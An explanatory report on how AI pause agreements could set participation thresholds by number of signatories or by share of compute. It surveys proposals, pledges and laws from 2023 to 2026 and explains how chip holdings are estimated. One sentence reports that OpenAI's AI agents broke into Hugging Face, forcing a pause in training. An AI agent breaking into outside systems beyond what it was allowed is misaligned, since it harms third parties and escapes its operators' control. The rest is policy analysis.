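# Counting participants by compute share or by number of signatories in AI pause agreements

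## What is a participation threshold, and what can it count?

A pause in AI development is an agreed halt or limit on training AI models beyond a stated level. Companies could agree on one by contract, and governments could agree on one by treaty. Either kind of agreement can include a participation threshold, which is a condition on who must join before the pause binds anyone. The threshold may be a number of members, such as any four of the leading developers, or a percentage, such as the owners of 70 per cent of the world's AI chips. Because developers differ greatly in size, the same signatures can meet one condition but not the other.

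The safety policies that AI companies publish mostly use a different trigger, based on what a model can do. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, described them in 2024 as if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats such commitments as a key part of companies' safety frameworks. A participation threshold depends only on who has signed. A pause agreement may well contain both triggers, so that members are bound once enough of them have joined, but must pause only when someone's model reaches a specified capability.

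### Why a developer may pause only if others do

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development. They asked the government because each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared the companies' position to the game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither defected. All may be safer if all developers slow down, but one that slows alone risks losing its customers and its lead.

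Companies sometimes pause on their own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that OpenAI had to pause its model training after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But a company that pauses to repair its own security can resume when it likes, so this is weak evidence that any company would accept an open-ended halt while rivals keep training. Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow down. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Anthropic committed on its own to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but Amodei left limits on the rate of progress to coordination among the leading companies, with government help.

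A government's willingness to pause can depend on what its rivals do. When asked in an interview whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable, US Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, partly because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* describes the remark as an example of the assurance dilemma, the old problem of knowing whether an adversary will keep its side of a bargain. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed pauses triggered by failed safety tests. They guessed that developers might accept the possible loss of billions of dollars in revenue only if they trusted the auditor, the tests were objective enough and their main competitors also took part, and that even this might not be enough.

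### Promises that bind only when enough others have made them

An assurance contract answers this worry by binding its signers only once enough others have signed. In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (1998), the economist Alexander Tabarrok illustrated the idea with a village facing a flood. A river is rising, and only a dike at least six feet high will hold it back. Each villager decides whether to help build it. The table gives one villager's payoff under three arrangements.

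| Arrangement | Others stay away, he stays away | Others stay away, he helps | Others help, he stays away | Others help, he helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0 | −100 | 950 | 900 |
| Work starts only if enough people come | 0 | 0 | 950 | 900 |
| Work starts only if everyone comes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 |

Without a contract, he does better staying home whatever the others do, for two different reasons. If the others stay home too, working on the dike would waste his effort (−100 against 0), which Tabarrok calls the assurance problem. If the others help, he gets the dike without doing the work (950 against 900), which is free-riding. For a developer, the −100 corresponds to stopping alone, which loses ground without adding safety, and the 950 corresponds to continuing to train while everyone else holds back.

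If the contract starts work only when enough people come, the −100 becomes 0, so signing is safe. Villagers are still just as tempted to free-ride unless the contract requires everyone, in which case a villager who stays home loses the dike too.

Requiring everyone to sign also has a weakness, because one refusal is enough to flood the village. If each villager expects the others to stay away, it is reasonable for all of them to stay away, so expecting the agreement to fail can make it fail. Tabarrok notes that even a small burden of signing, such as the walk to the town hall, makes this worse. A company that signs a pause agreement early would bear some burden of that kind, if only legal fees and nervous investors.

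His remedy is the dominant assurance contract. An organiser offers a contract to N people and sets a threshold of K acceptances. If fewer than K accept, the organiser pays a bonus to each person who did. If K or more accept, each of them pays a price and the organiser supplies the good. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives an example in which a donor would pay $80 for a good worth $100 to him. If the contract fails he collects the bonus, and if his donation makes it succeed he gains $20, so he should donate either way. When K equals N, accepting is the best choice whatever a person believes about the others. When K is lower, Tabarrok finds that exactly K people accept and the rest free-ride, but the model does not determine which people accept. With seven equal developers and a threshold of five, there would be 21 possible groups of five.

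Tabarrok wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that such bonuses have worked in laboratory experiments he ran with Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas. AI companies differ greatly from laboratory subjects, and a pause would need somebody rich enough to promise a bonus that mattered to them. The guarantee also weakens when people don't know how much others value the good. In one version of Tabarrok's model, each person's value for the good is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A profit-seeking organiser with a large group then sets K at about half the group, and the contract succeeds only half the time.

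The threshold in these examples is a number of people, but it can also be an amount. In the streetlight example from Bagnoli and Lipman's *Provision of Public Goods* (1989), neighbours each give any sum they like. A collector buys the light if the total covers its price and otherwise returns the money. Bagnoli and Lipman proved that the outcomes of this game are exactly those that no group of neighbours could improve on by acting alone. This is because, when the total only just covers the price, a neighbour who gives slightly less gets no light at all.

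Their proof assumes that everyone knows what the light is worth to everyone else. It also excludes some equilibria that Tabarrok considers, including the one in which nobody gives because nobody expects others to. It does so by assuming that players avoid any strategy that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. Full knowledge is more plausible among a handful of developers who watch one another closely than in a town, though no developer can be sure how much a rival really wants a pause.

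The right threshold depends on whether a pause, like a streetlight, is all-or-nothing. Alaga and Schuett warn that under a voluntary scheme a single developer who does not take part might be enough to cause severe harm. If that is right, a pause is close to all-or-nothing, and the threshold should require every developer capable of causing the harm, even though any one of them could then block the agreement by refusing to join. If each additional member makes the world somewhat safer, a lower threshold is worth having. Bagnoli and Lipman found that when a public good can be provided in several sizes, a single round of contributions no longer guarantees the efficient result, and they needed repeated rounds to restore it.

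### The vocabulary of compute

A threshold that counts an amount, rather than the number of participants, requires a unit. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. A model's training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, used to train it. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ of these operations a second, 10,000 chips running at full speed for 100 days perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

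FLOP measures the computation used in a training run. The usual unit for the computing capacity a developer owns is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the peak capacity of one Nvidia H100 AI chip. A chip with half that peak capacity counts as 0.5 H100e.

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability. Alaga and Schuett adopt a definition under which frontier models are "close to, or exceeding, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models" and also differ from other models in scale, design or mix of capabilities. This standard rises as the best models improve, so a developer can stop being a frontier developer if its own models do not improve. An open-weight developer publishes the trained parameters of its models so that others can run and modify them, and it cannot recall those copies.

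### Four rules

Under a headcount rule, the pause begins once a set number of developers or states has joined. If M is the group of members and k the required number, the condition is

number of members in M ≥ k

Under a share rule, the members must together hold a set percentage of compute or chip supply. The total of which drafters take the share is the base. If q is the required percentage, the condition is

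(compute held by the members of M) ÷ (base) ≥ q

A combined rule requires both a minimum number of signatories and a minimum share of the total, as the Kyoto Protocol did for greenhouse gas emissions. A named-party rule requires particular, listed developers or states to join, as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty does. Drafters can also mix the types. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, proposes a pledge by individual researchers to stop work for some months once at least N employees of each frontier lab have signed. This is a headcount within each lab, but the labs are in effect named parties because each must supply N signatures.

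Three hypothetical developers show how the two rules can give different results. Alder owns 700,000 H100e, Birch 200,000 and Cedar 100,000. The headcount rule requires two members, and the share rule requires 60 per cent of the three developers' combined 1 million H100e.

| Who has signed | Members | Share of compute | Two members? | 60 per cent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1 | 70% | no | yes |
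| Birch and Cedar | 2 | 30% | yes | no |
| Alder and Cedar | 2 | 80% | yes | yes |
| All three | 3 | 100% | yes | yes |

Birch and Cedar can start a pause under the headcount rule while Alder, which has more than twice their combined compute, keeps training. Alder can satisfy the compute-share rule alone, so the pause could start with no other participant. A rule that combines headcount and compute share requires Alder and at least one other party. A named-party rule that lists Alder and Birch is not met if only Alder and Cedar sign, even though they hold 80 per cent of the compute.

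If cloud companies, universities and governments own another million H100e, and the drafters choose all AI chips as the base, the three developers together hold 50 per cent. They cannot reach 60 per cent even if all three join, although nobody outside the agreement has refused anything.

Headcounts have a similar weakness because they depend on what counts as one participant. If Birch splits into two companies and both sign, they satisfy the two-member headcount rule, but their combined compute share is still 20 per cent. If the agreement counts states instead, and Alder and Birch are in the same country, the three developers account for only two possible members.

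### Who is on the list

A headcount requires a roster, meaning a list of who counts. A compute share requires one too, because somebody has to decide whose chips go into the numerator. The length of the roster changes what a fixed number of signatures means. In a comment on a US framework for testing models before release, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) put the number of frontier labs at roughly five. The LessWrong proposal names seven: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Four signatures would be 80 per cent of a five-lab roster and 57 per cent of a seven-lab roster.

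Drafters could list the parties to be counted by name, and nobody would have to measure anything until a new company appeared. More often, a test decides who is on the list. Laws on frontier AI commonly base this test on the compute a developer has used in training, its revenue, or both. For states, the natural test is capacity. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) anticipates that signatories will press others to join until all the states that could house frontier AI development are members, and identifying those states requires some knowledge of their chips and data centres. A headcount rule therefore usually requires some measurement of compute, unless the list is fixed by name or the test is revenue alone.

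A headcount depends less on accurate compute estimates than a share rule does. Suppose the roster includes every developer with at least 50,000 H100e, and inspectors underestimate one developer's holdings by 40 per cent. If that developer is Cedar, the smallest, it appears to have 60,000 and stays on the roster, so the headcount doesn't change. If it is Alder, its holdings appear to be 420,000 out of a total of 720,000, which lowers its share from 70 to 58 per cent. Alder alone would then no longer meet a threshold set between those two figures.

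A compute threshold for participation also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. According to the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), AI capabilities grow from both more computing power and better algorithms, so the size of chip cluster that inspectors must monitor would have to fall by a factor of three each year to keep the same check on final capabilities. If a participation threshold followed the same rate, one set at 50,000 H100e would have to drop to about 17,000 after one year and below 6,000 after two. Each cut could bring in developers whom nobody had thought to invite when the agreement opened for signature.

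## Which AI pause proposals and pledges say who must take part?

Most proposals for an AI pause do not specify how many parties must join before anyone has to stop. They name the states that matter most, or refer loosely to competitors or the industry. One proposed pledge requires a minimum number of participants, but that number has not been filled in. None of the conditions described below is based on compute share. Several of the best-known texts of 2026 do not propose a pause, and their signatories made requests or promises that did not depend on who else signed.

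### Treaties built around the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have the United States and China lead a coalition of states and be the first members of the Executive Council, which governs the agreement. The council could admit other states that have significant power or particular leverage over AI development. MIRI wants only a small number of parties to have to consent to amendments, so that the rules can change quickly. The coalition would grow to include as many countries as possible.

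MIRI chose this design because others could soon catch up with developers that stopped. MIRI estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Two states could therefore start a halt, but a halt lasting decades would need nearly every state to take part. MIRI expects the two powers to bring in almost all other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and by imposing sanctions where those offers fail.

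In practice this is close to a rule that names China and the United States as required parties, since a hundred other signatures could not replace either one. MIRI accepts that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and also sets out a staged version that would build up to the full treaty.

The draft's numerical limits apply to what members may do. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rules would reach universities and small companies that no list of frontier developers would include. Even a state without a frontier developer would therefore accept restrictions by joining.

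In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, published in July 2026, Lennart Finke assumes a larger founding group of 33 parties, made up of China and NATO's 32 member states. He does not argue for this membership because his subject is when the limits should loosen. The list is a poor guide to who can build or supply frontier AI. It includes Iceland but omits Taiwan and South Korea, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips and the specialised memory those chips need.

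Finke also plans for the case in which some weaker states stay out and one of them later acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, so he recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawal, which would let members leave before the newcomer finished building. The scenario also matters for the rules on joining, because a membership that was large enough when the treaty began could become too small without any member leaving. Drafters would miss this if they checked the participation threshold only at the start.

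### Pledges that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic pledged in June 2026 to slow down only if every rival did the same, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches commentary hostile to the company. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic will never have to keep the pledge because at least one rival will never slow down.

The strength of this criticism depends on how many rivals there are. If each rival had an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, all four of Anthropic's rivals on a list of five labs would agree 41 per cent of the time. On a list of seven, all six would agree 26 per cent of the time. Real decisions would not be independent, because a company that sees its competitors sign has more reason to sign too. But a pledge that depends on "every rival" still needs a list of rivals, or nobody can tell when it has come into force.

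Alaga and Schuett's scheme for coordinated pausing may depend on a developer's main competitors taking part, and developers could easily disagree about who those are. For example, a small company might count all the larger ones, while the market leader might count only the company in second place.

The pledge for individual researchers, proposed in May 2026, comes closer to a headcount rule. The proposer did not set the number of signatures needed at each lab or how long signers would then stop work. The proposer hoped to learn from a survey under what conditions researchers would act. A website would show a running count of signatures at each lab, with the labs' names hidden, so that signers could see how close the pledge was to taking effect.

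Counting within each lab is much stricter than counting everyone together. If N were 100 and the list had seven labs, the pledge would need at least 700 signatures. But with 200 signatures at each of six labs and 99 at the seventh, the total would be 1,299 and nobody would have to stop. The count could also go down, because the proposer wanted people to revoke their pledge when they left the lab where they made it.

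The proposer's list of seven labs includes two Chinese ones, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the plan looks weakest there. Western researchers might not take part if the list left out the Chinese labs. But researchers at those labs may face more government scrutiny than their Western counterparts, and consequences worse than losing a job. The pledge needs N people at every lab, so it would not take effect if too many researchers at either Chinese lab were afraid to sign.

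### A slowdown among democracies

In his September essay, Amodei proposed slowing AI progress without halting it, in three steps with different participants. First, other frontier companies would match Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators. Frontier companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, the United States and other democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The steps could overlap or come in a different order. Amodei defined the group in the second step by type of government and gave no minimum number of companies or countries. He added that some of the most useful coordination between companies is legally difficult and would need government support.

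Chinese companies have no part in the second step, but China still limits how far that step can go. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Amodei's argument that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, protect models better against theft, and stop unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. Under this plan, the democracies do not need China's signature as long as they keep their lead.

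The plan therefore depends on how large the lead is and how long the slowdown lasts. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. If American companies slowed to half their present speed and Chinese developers didn't slow down, a seven-month gap would close in about 14 months. Export controls might lengthen that by slowing China as well, but nobody can say by how much. The writer Alberto suggests in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the West could keep its dominance under Amodei's plan because China is too far behind. On Finke's estimate, the lead would survive a short slowdown but not a two-year one, unless the controls worked very well.

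The heads of rival companies welcomed the essay. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and said that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the call, but he thought that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities is a much smaller promise than limiting progress. Alberto adds that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed support.

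Governments were less welcoming. Alberto reports that US President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, and that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of global AI governance. Amodei's second step needs some help from Washington and his third needs Beijing's, so company heads' support matters less than it seems to. The Chinese reaction also shows that when the founding group is defined by type of government, an excluded state can easily say the agreement was designed against it.

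### Statements with no participation condition

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Heads of research at newer companies also signed, among them John Schulman of Thinking Machines, as did Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. They asked only for government support in building tools for slowing down, and none of them promised to stop anything.

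Some signatories added personal comments, which differed about who should act first. Schulman wanted the labs to begin designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government got involved. Sutskever wrote that the effort "works only if it is done internationally" and that a badly designed scheme could make things worse.

The 1,386 signatures show how widespread the concern is, but a single total would not show whether a pledge like the researchers' had taken effect, because that depends on each lab reaching its own number. Schulman's and Sutskever's signatures would not have counted towards that pledge, because their companies, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, are not among its seven labs.

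According to the MIRI draft, tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and members of the public signed a late 2025 statement on superintelligence. They called for a prohibition until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely. These conditions cover when a ban could end, but not which governments have to adopt it before it begins.

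Company leaders and Trump signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* lists the signatories as Trump, Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee these measures. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. The accord has no legal force. Each company made its commitments individually, so they did not depend on a minimum number of signatures.

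Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists several executives who came to the meeting but did not sign: Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir. Amazon and Microsoft run two of the largest cloud businesses, and other developers train models on their chips. Their absence would have little effect on a count of frontier labs but would noticeably lower the share of compute covered.

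The same six signatures would count differently on different rosters. Nvidia mainly sells chips to the companies that train frontier models. The other five signatories are the five American companies on the researchers' list of seven. If that list were the roster for a pause, a rule requiring five developers could take effect without Alibaba or DeepSeek, but a rule requiring six would need at least one of them.

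That autumn, Anthropic postponed pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It did not make the delay conditional on its rivals. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and that the company alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough to resume. The same commentary reports an earlier delay that set the company back more. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months by holding back a model from February to June. That loss gives Anthropic good reason to ask its rivals to join the next delay.

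### Laws that bind every company at once

Amodei announced the delay on 30 November in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

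Only the first of these reasons depends on who joins. The commentator thezvi takes it to be an objection to an American pause that China does not match. He asks Amodei to say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties, and suspects the answer is no. If he is right, no participation threshold would win Amodei over, because Amodei's other two reasons would still apply if every country signed.

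Amodei wants Congress to act instead. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) says that his five principles for legislation apply to companies at or near the frontier. Those companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, accept testing by the government or approved auditors, and admit independent evaluators. They would also have to wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The fifth principle concerns the pace of development.

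According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei considered two ways of writing that fifth principle into law. Congress could limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, or it could ban training and deploying models above a certain capability unless they had adequate safeguards. He preferred the ban, with a government agency setting the thresholds.

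A law of this kind solves the assurance problem inside one country. No American developer has to wait for another to sign, because the law binds all of them on the same day. But the dispute about who counts becomes a dispute about the legal definition of a frontier company. The law also would not bind a company training models in China, so Congress would have the same worry about rivals that companies have now.

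A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published a statement for OpenAI. UA.News reports that they proposed a limit on how far a superintelligence may exceed human abilities, which would rise as safety methods improve. A company would have to show that it had protected itself against the risks of one level before moving to the next. They wanted the whole industry to accept common safety rules, because otherwise a careful company would lose out to a careless one. They did not say who would make companies join, what governments would do, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei, by contrast, described a law without a worldwide agreement.

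### The texts compared

The table's fourth column gives a number only where it is a condition for taking part. The 1,386 signatures on the employees' statement and the six companies in the White House accord are counts of who signed, not required numbers.

| Text | Date | Who has to take part | Number required | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing | 2023 | Main competitors | None | Depends on who counts as a main competitor |
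| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | November 2025 | The United States and China, then as many states as possible | Two named states lead | A proposal, with no signatories |
| Researchers' pledge | May 2026 | Employees of each of seven labs | N per lab, left open | Labs off the list, such as Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence |
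| Anthropic's pledge, as Tech Trenches describes it | June 2026 | Every rival | All | Any rival that refuses |
| *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* | July 2026 | NATO members and China | 33 states, as an assumption | Taiwan, South Korea and other non-members |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | July 2026 | No condition | None | Employees signed, not companies or governments |
| Amodei's first essay | September 2026 | Frontier companies in democratic countries, then governments | None | Chinese companies, until the global step |
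| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | No condition | None | Amazon, Microsoft, AMD and Palantir; all Chinese companies |
| Amodei's second essay | 30 November 2026 | Companies at or near the frontier, under US law | None | Developers beyond the reach of US law |
| Altman and Brockman's statement | 30 November 2026 | The whole industry | None | Governments, whose role it leaves open |

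## How is a share of compute or chip supply measured, and whose share is it?

Chip companies do not consistently disclose how many AI chips they sell, and developers rarely disclose how many they use. Anyone calculating a member's share of the world's compute therefore has to estimate both the member's chips and the total. A developer can use a large share of the world's chips while owning almost none of them, so its share depends on whether use or ownership is counted. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, publishes separate estimates of the chips sold, owned and used.

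### From company accounts to H100-equivalents

Measuring a share of compute starts with counting chip deliveries. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers the main designers of AI chips, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch measures a chip's peak capacity in 8-bit operations per second. On that measure, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e), and a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips count as roughly 660,000.

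Nvidia's chips make up over 60 per cent of the total. Epoch AI estimates their number in four steps:

1. Take Nvidia's computing revenue, which the company reports every quarter. It came to $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025.
2. Divide that revenue among chip models, using what Nvidia tells investors about the sales of each generation.
3. Divide each model's revenue by its average price, which press reports and analysts supply. For the H100 in 2024, Epoch AI used a range of $25,000 to $32,000.
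4. Convert the resulting number of chips into H100e.

Revenue of $28 billion would mean 1.12 million H100s at the lowest price in that range and 875,000 at the highest.

Epoch AI could check its results against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China in both cases. Epoch AI's method gave 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. A typical Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the Blackwell gap alone is more than a million H100e.

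The evidence for other chips is thinner. Google does not disclose how many TPUs it has, so Epoch AI works from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and an estimate of what they cost to make. For Huawei it combines analysts' figures. New evidence can change these estimates substantially. Epoch AI raised its estimate of Google's TPU compute by 36 per cent in January 2026. In March it cut its count of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after using Amazon's own disclosures, which removed some 700,000 H100e from Amazon's total. A revision like this could lower a company's share of world compute by a few points even if its chip holdings had not changed.

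Epoch AI assigns the chips to owners by starting from Nvidia's statements that its largest cloud and technology customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. It divides that revenue among the companies using analysts' estimates, and checks the result against their capital spending. It raises these buyers' chip counts by 3 to 6 per cent because they probably pay 5 to 10 per cent less per chip than others. The evidence is better for the cloud company CoreWeave, which has published its number of chips and its power capacity, and for SpaceX, which bought Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, and has disclosed much about its two large data centres.

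### Four ways to assign the same chips

A chip can count towards the company that owns it, the developer that uses it, the state where the owner has its headquarters, or the state where the data centre stands. These can differ when chips are rented. SpaceX owns Colossus 1, a data centre near Memphis, Tennessee, and agreed in May 2026 to rent all of it to Anthropic. Oracle, a US company, rents chips to Chinese customers, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance, reportedly in data centres outside China.

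| Chips count towards | Colossus 1 | Oracle chips that ByteDance rents |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | SpaceX | Oracle |
| The user | Anthropic | ByteDance |
| The state where the owner is based | United States | United States |
| The state where the data centre stands | United States | The host country |

For a pause between developers, it is natural to count chips toward the user's share, because the user decides which models they train. An owner could promise a pause on its tenants' behalf only if its contracts let it restrict what they train. The choice is harder between states, because the United States can regulate Oracle while the host country can regulate the data center, so both could claim the same chips. An agreement that allowed this would count those chips twice.

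Ownership is the best documented of the four. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter, or around 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent in total. CoreWeave owned about 4 per cent (852,000 H100e) and SpaceX about 3 per cent (roughly 550,000 H100e).

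OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in these figures because they rent nearly all of their compute. If a share rule credited compute to its owners, their signatures would hardly change the total. Google's signature would add 25 percentage points, partly from chips it rents to Anthropic.

Counting by the owner's home state gives the United States at least 78 per cent, from the five largest owners, CoreWeave and SpaceX alone. A threshold of 80 per cent could therefore be met with no Chinese member, since it would need only two more points from the many smaller cloud companies and other owners outside China.

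Smuggling makes the Chinese share less certain but does not change that result. The 5 per cent covers chips that Chinese companies bought legally or that Chinese designers made. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought another 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, about 3 per cent of the world's stock, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines evidence of chips leaving legal supply chains, mostly from indictments and journalists' investigations, with evidence about sellers on China's grey market. Epoch AI added these chips to its ownership data on 30 April 2026 and shows them separately from China's legal holdings. Legal and smuggled chips together make up a little over 8 per cent of the world's stock, and would make up about 13 per cent at the top of the smuggling estimate.

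Assigning chips to the user's home state raises the Chinese figure again, because Chinese developers rent compute abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled chips and remote access through the cloud, and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is about an eighth of the world's compute, so an 80 per cent threshold could still be met without China, but a 90 per cent threshold could not.

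The fourth method, counting by the data centre's location, has the least evidence. Epoch AI's ownership estimates do not cover location, and its separate data on individual sites cover only a minority of the world's chips. American cloud companies often build abroad, so the US share by location must be smaller than its share by ownership, but by an unknown amount. Governments have also encouraged companies to build AI data centres in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Such "sovereign AI" projects brought in 15 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025.

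US lawmakers have proposed rules that would affect both of these gaps. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* describes a Remote Access Security Act, which would stop Chinese companies from renting American cloud compute, and a Chip Security Act, which would require chips' locations to be verified. If both became law, Chinese users would lose some of their share of compute and officials would know more about where chips are.

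### What the five leading labs use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute that five American developers had available for research, training and inference (running finished models for users). The medians below are for December 2025, and Epoch AI gives each interval a 90 per cent probability of containing the true value. The last two columns are calculated from the medians, and the final one uses a world total of 16 million H100e in operation.

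| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval | Share of the five | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% | 4% |
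| Total | 6,127,000 | | 100% | 38% |

The evidence differs by developer. OpenAI disclosed that it was using 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into chips by assuming that each year OpenAI added Nvidia models in the same proportions as Nvidia sold them. The mix matters a lot because a megawatt can run about 690 H100e of Hopper chips or 1,210 H100e of Blackwells. As a check, Epoch AI also made an estimate from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025, and got 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million from the power figure.

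For Anthropic, the main evidence is a memo in which OpenAI told its own investors that its rival had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. Epoch AI widened its uncertainty interval to allow for bias. By that figure, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, yet it reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much on cloud compute that year. Fast growth late in the year, cheaper chips or a mistake in either figure could explain the gap.

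The estimate for Google DeepMind requires the most guesswork. Epoch AI starts with the 5 million H100e that Google owns and assumes that 69 per cent of them, or 3.4 million, were running. Google's finance chief had said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35 per cent of that half and 57 per cent of the other, or 46 per cent overall. That gives DeepMind about 1.58 million H100e, but Epoch AI thinks the true share of running chips could be anywhere from 32 to 67 per cent. Meta's figure depends on a similar guess, because Meta also uses its chips to choose posts and advertisements for its social networks.

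SpaceXAI's estimate has the narrowest range because SpaceX has disclosed so much about its sites. The documentation gives a median of 635,000 and the announcement gives 615,000, a difference that barely affects the total.

Even with a perfect inventory of chips, it could be unclear which ones count toward a developer's share. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI neither pays for nor controls. Epoch AI leaves those chips out of OpenAI's total, though they may equal as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. It does count the chips that run Anthropic's models on other companies' cloud services, because Anthropic pays for them. A share rule would need to settle such cases in its text, since a developer near the threshold could otherwise change its share by restructuring its contracts.

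### How the base changes the result

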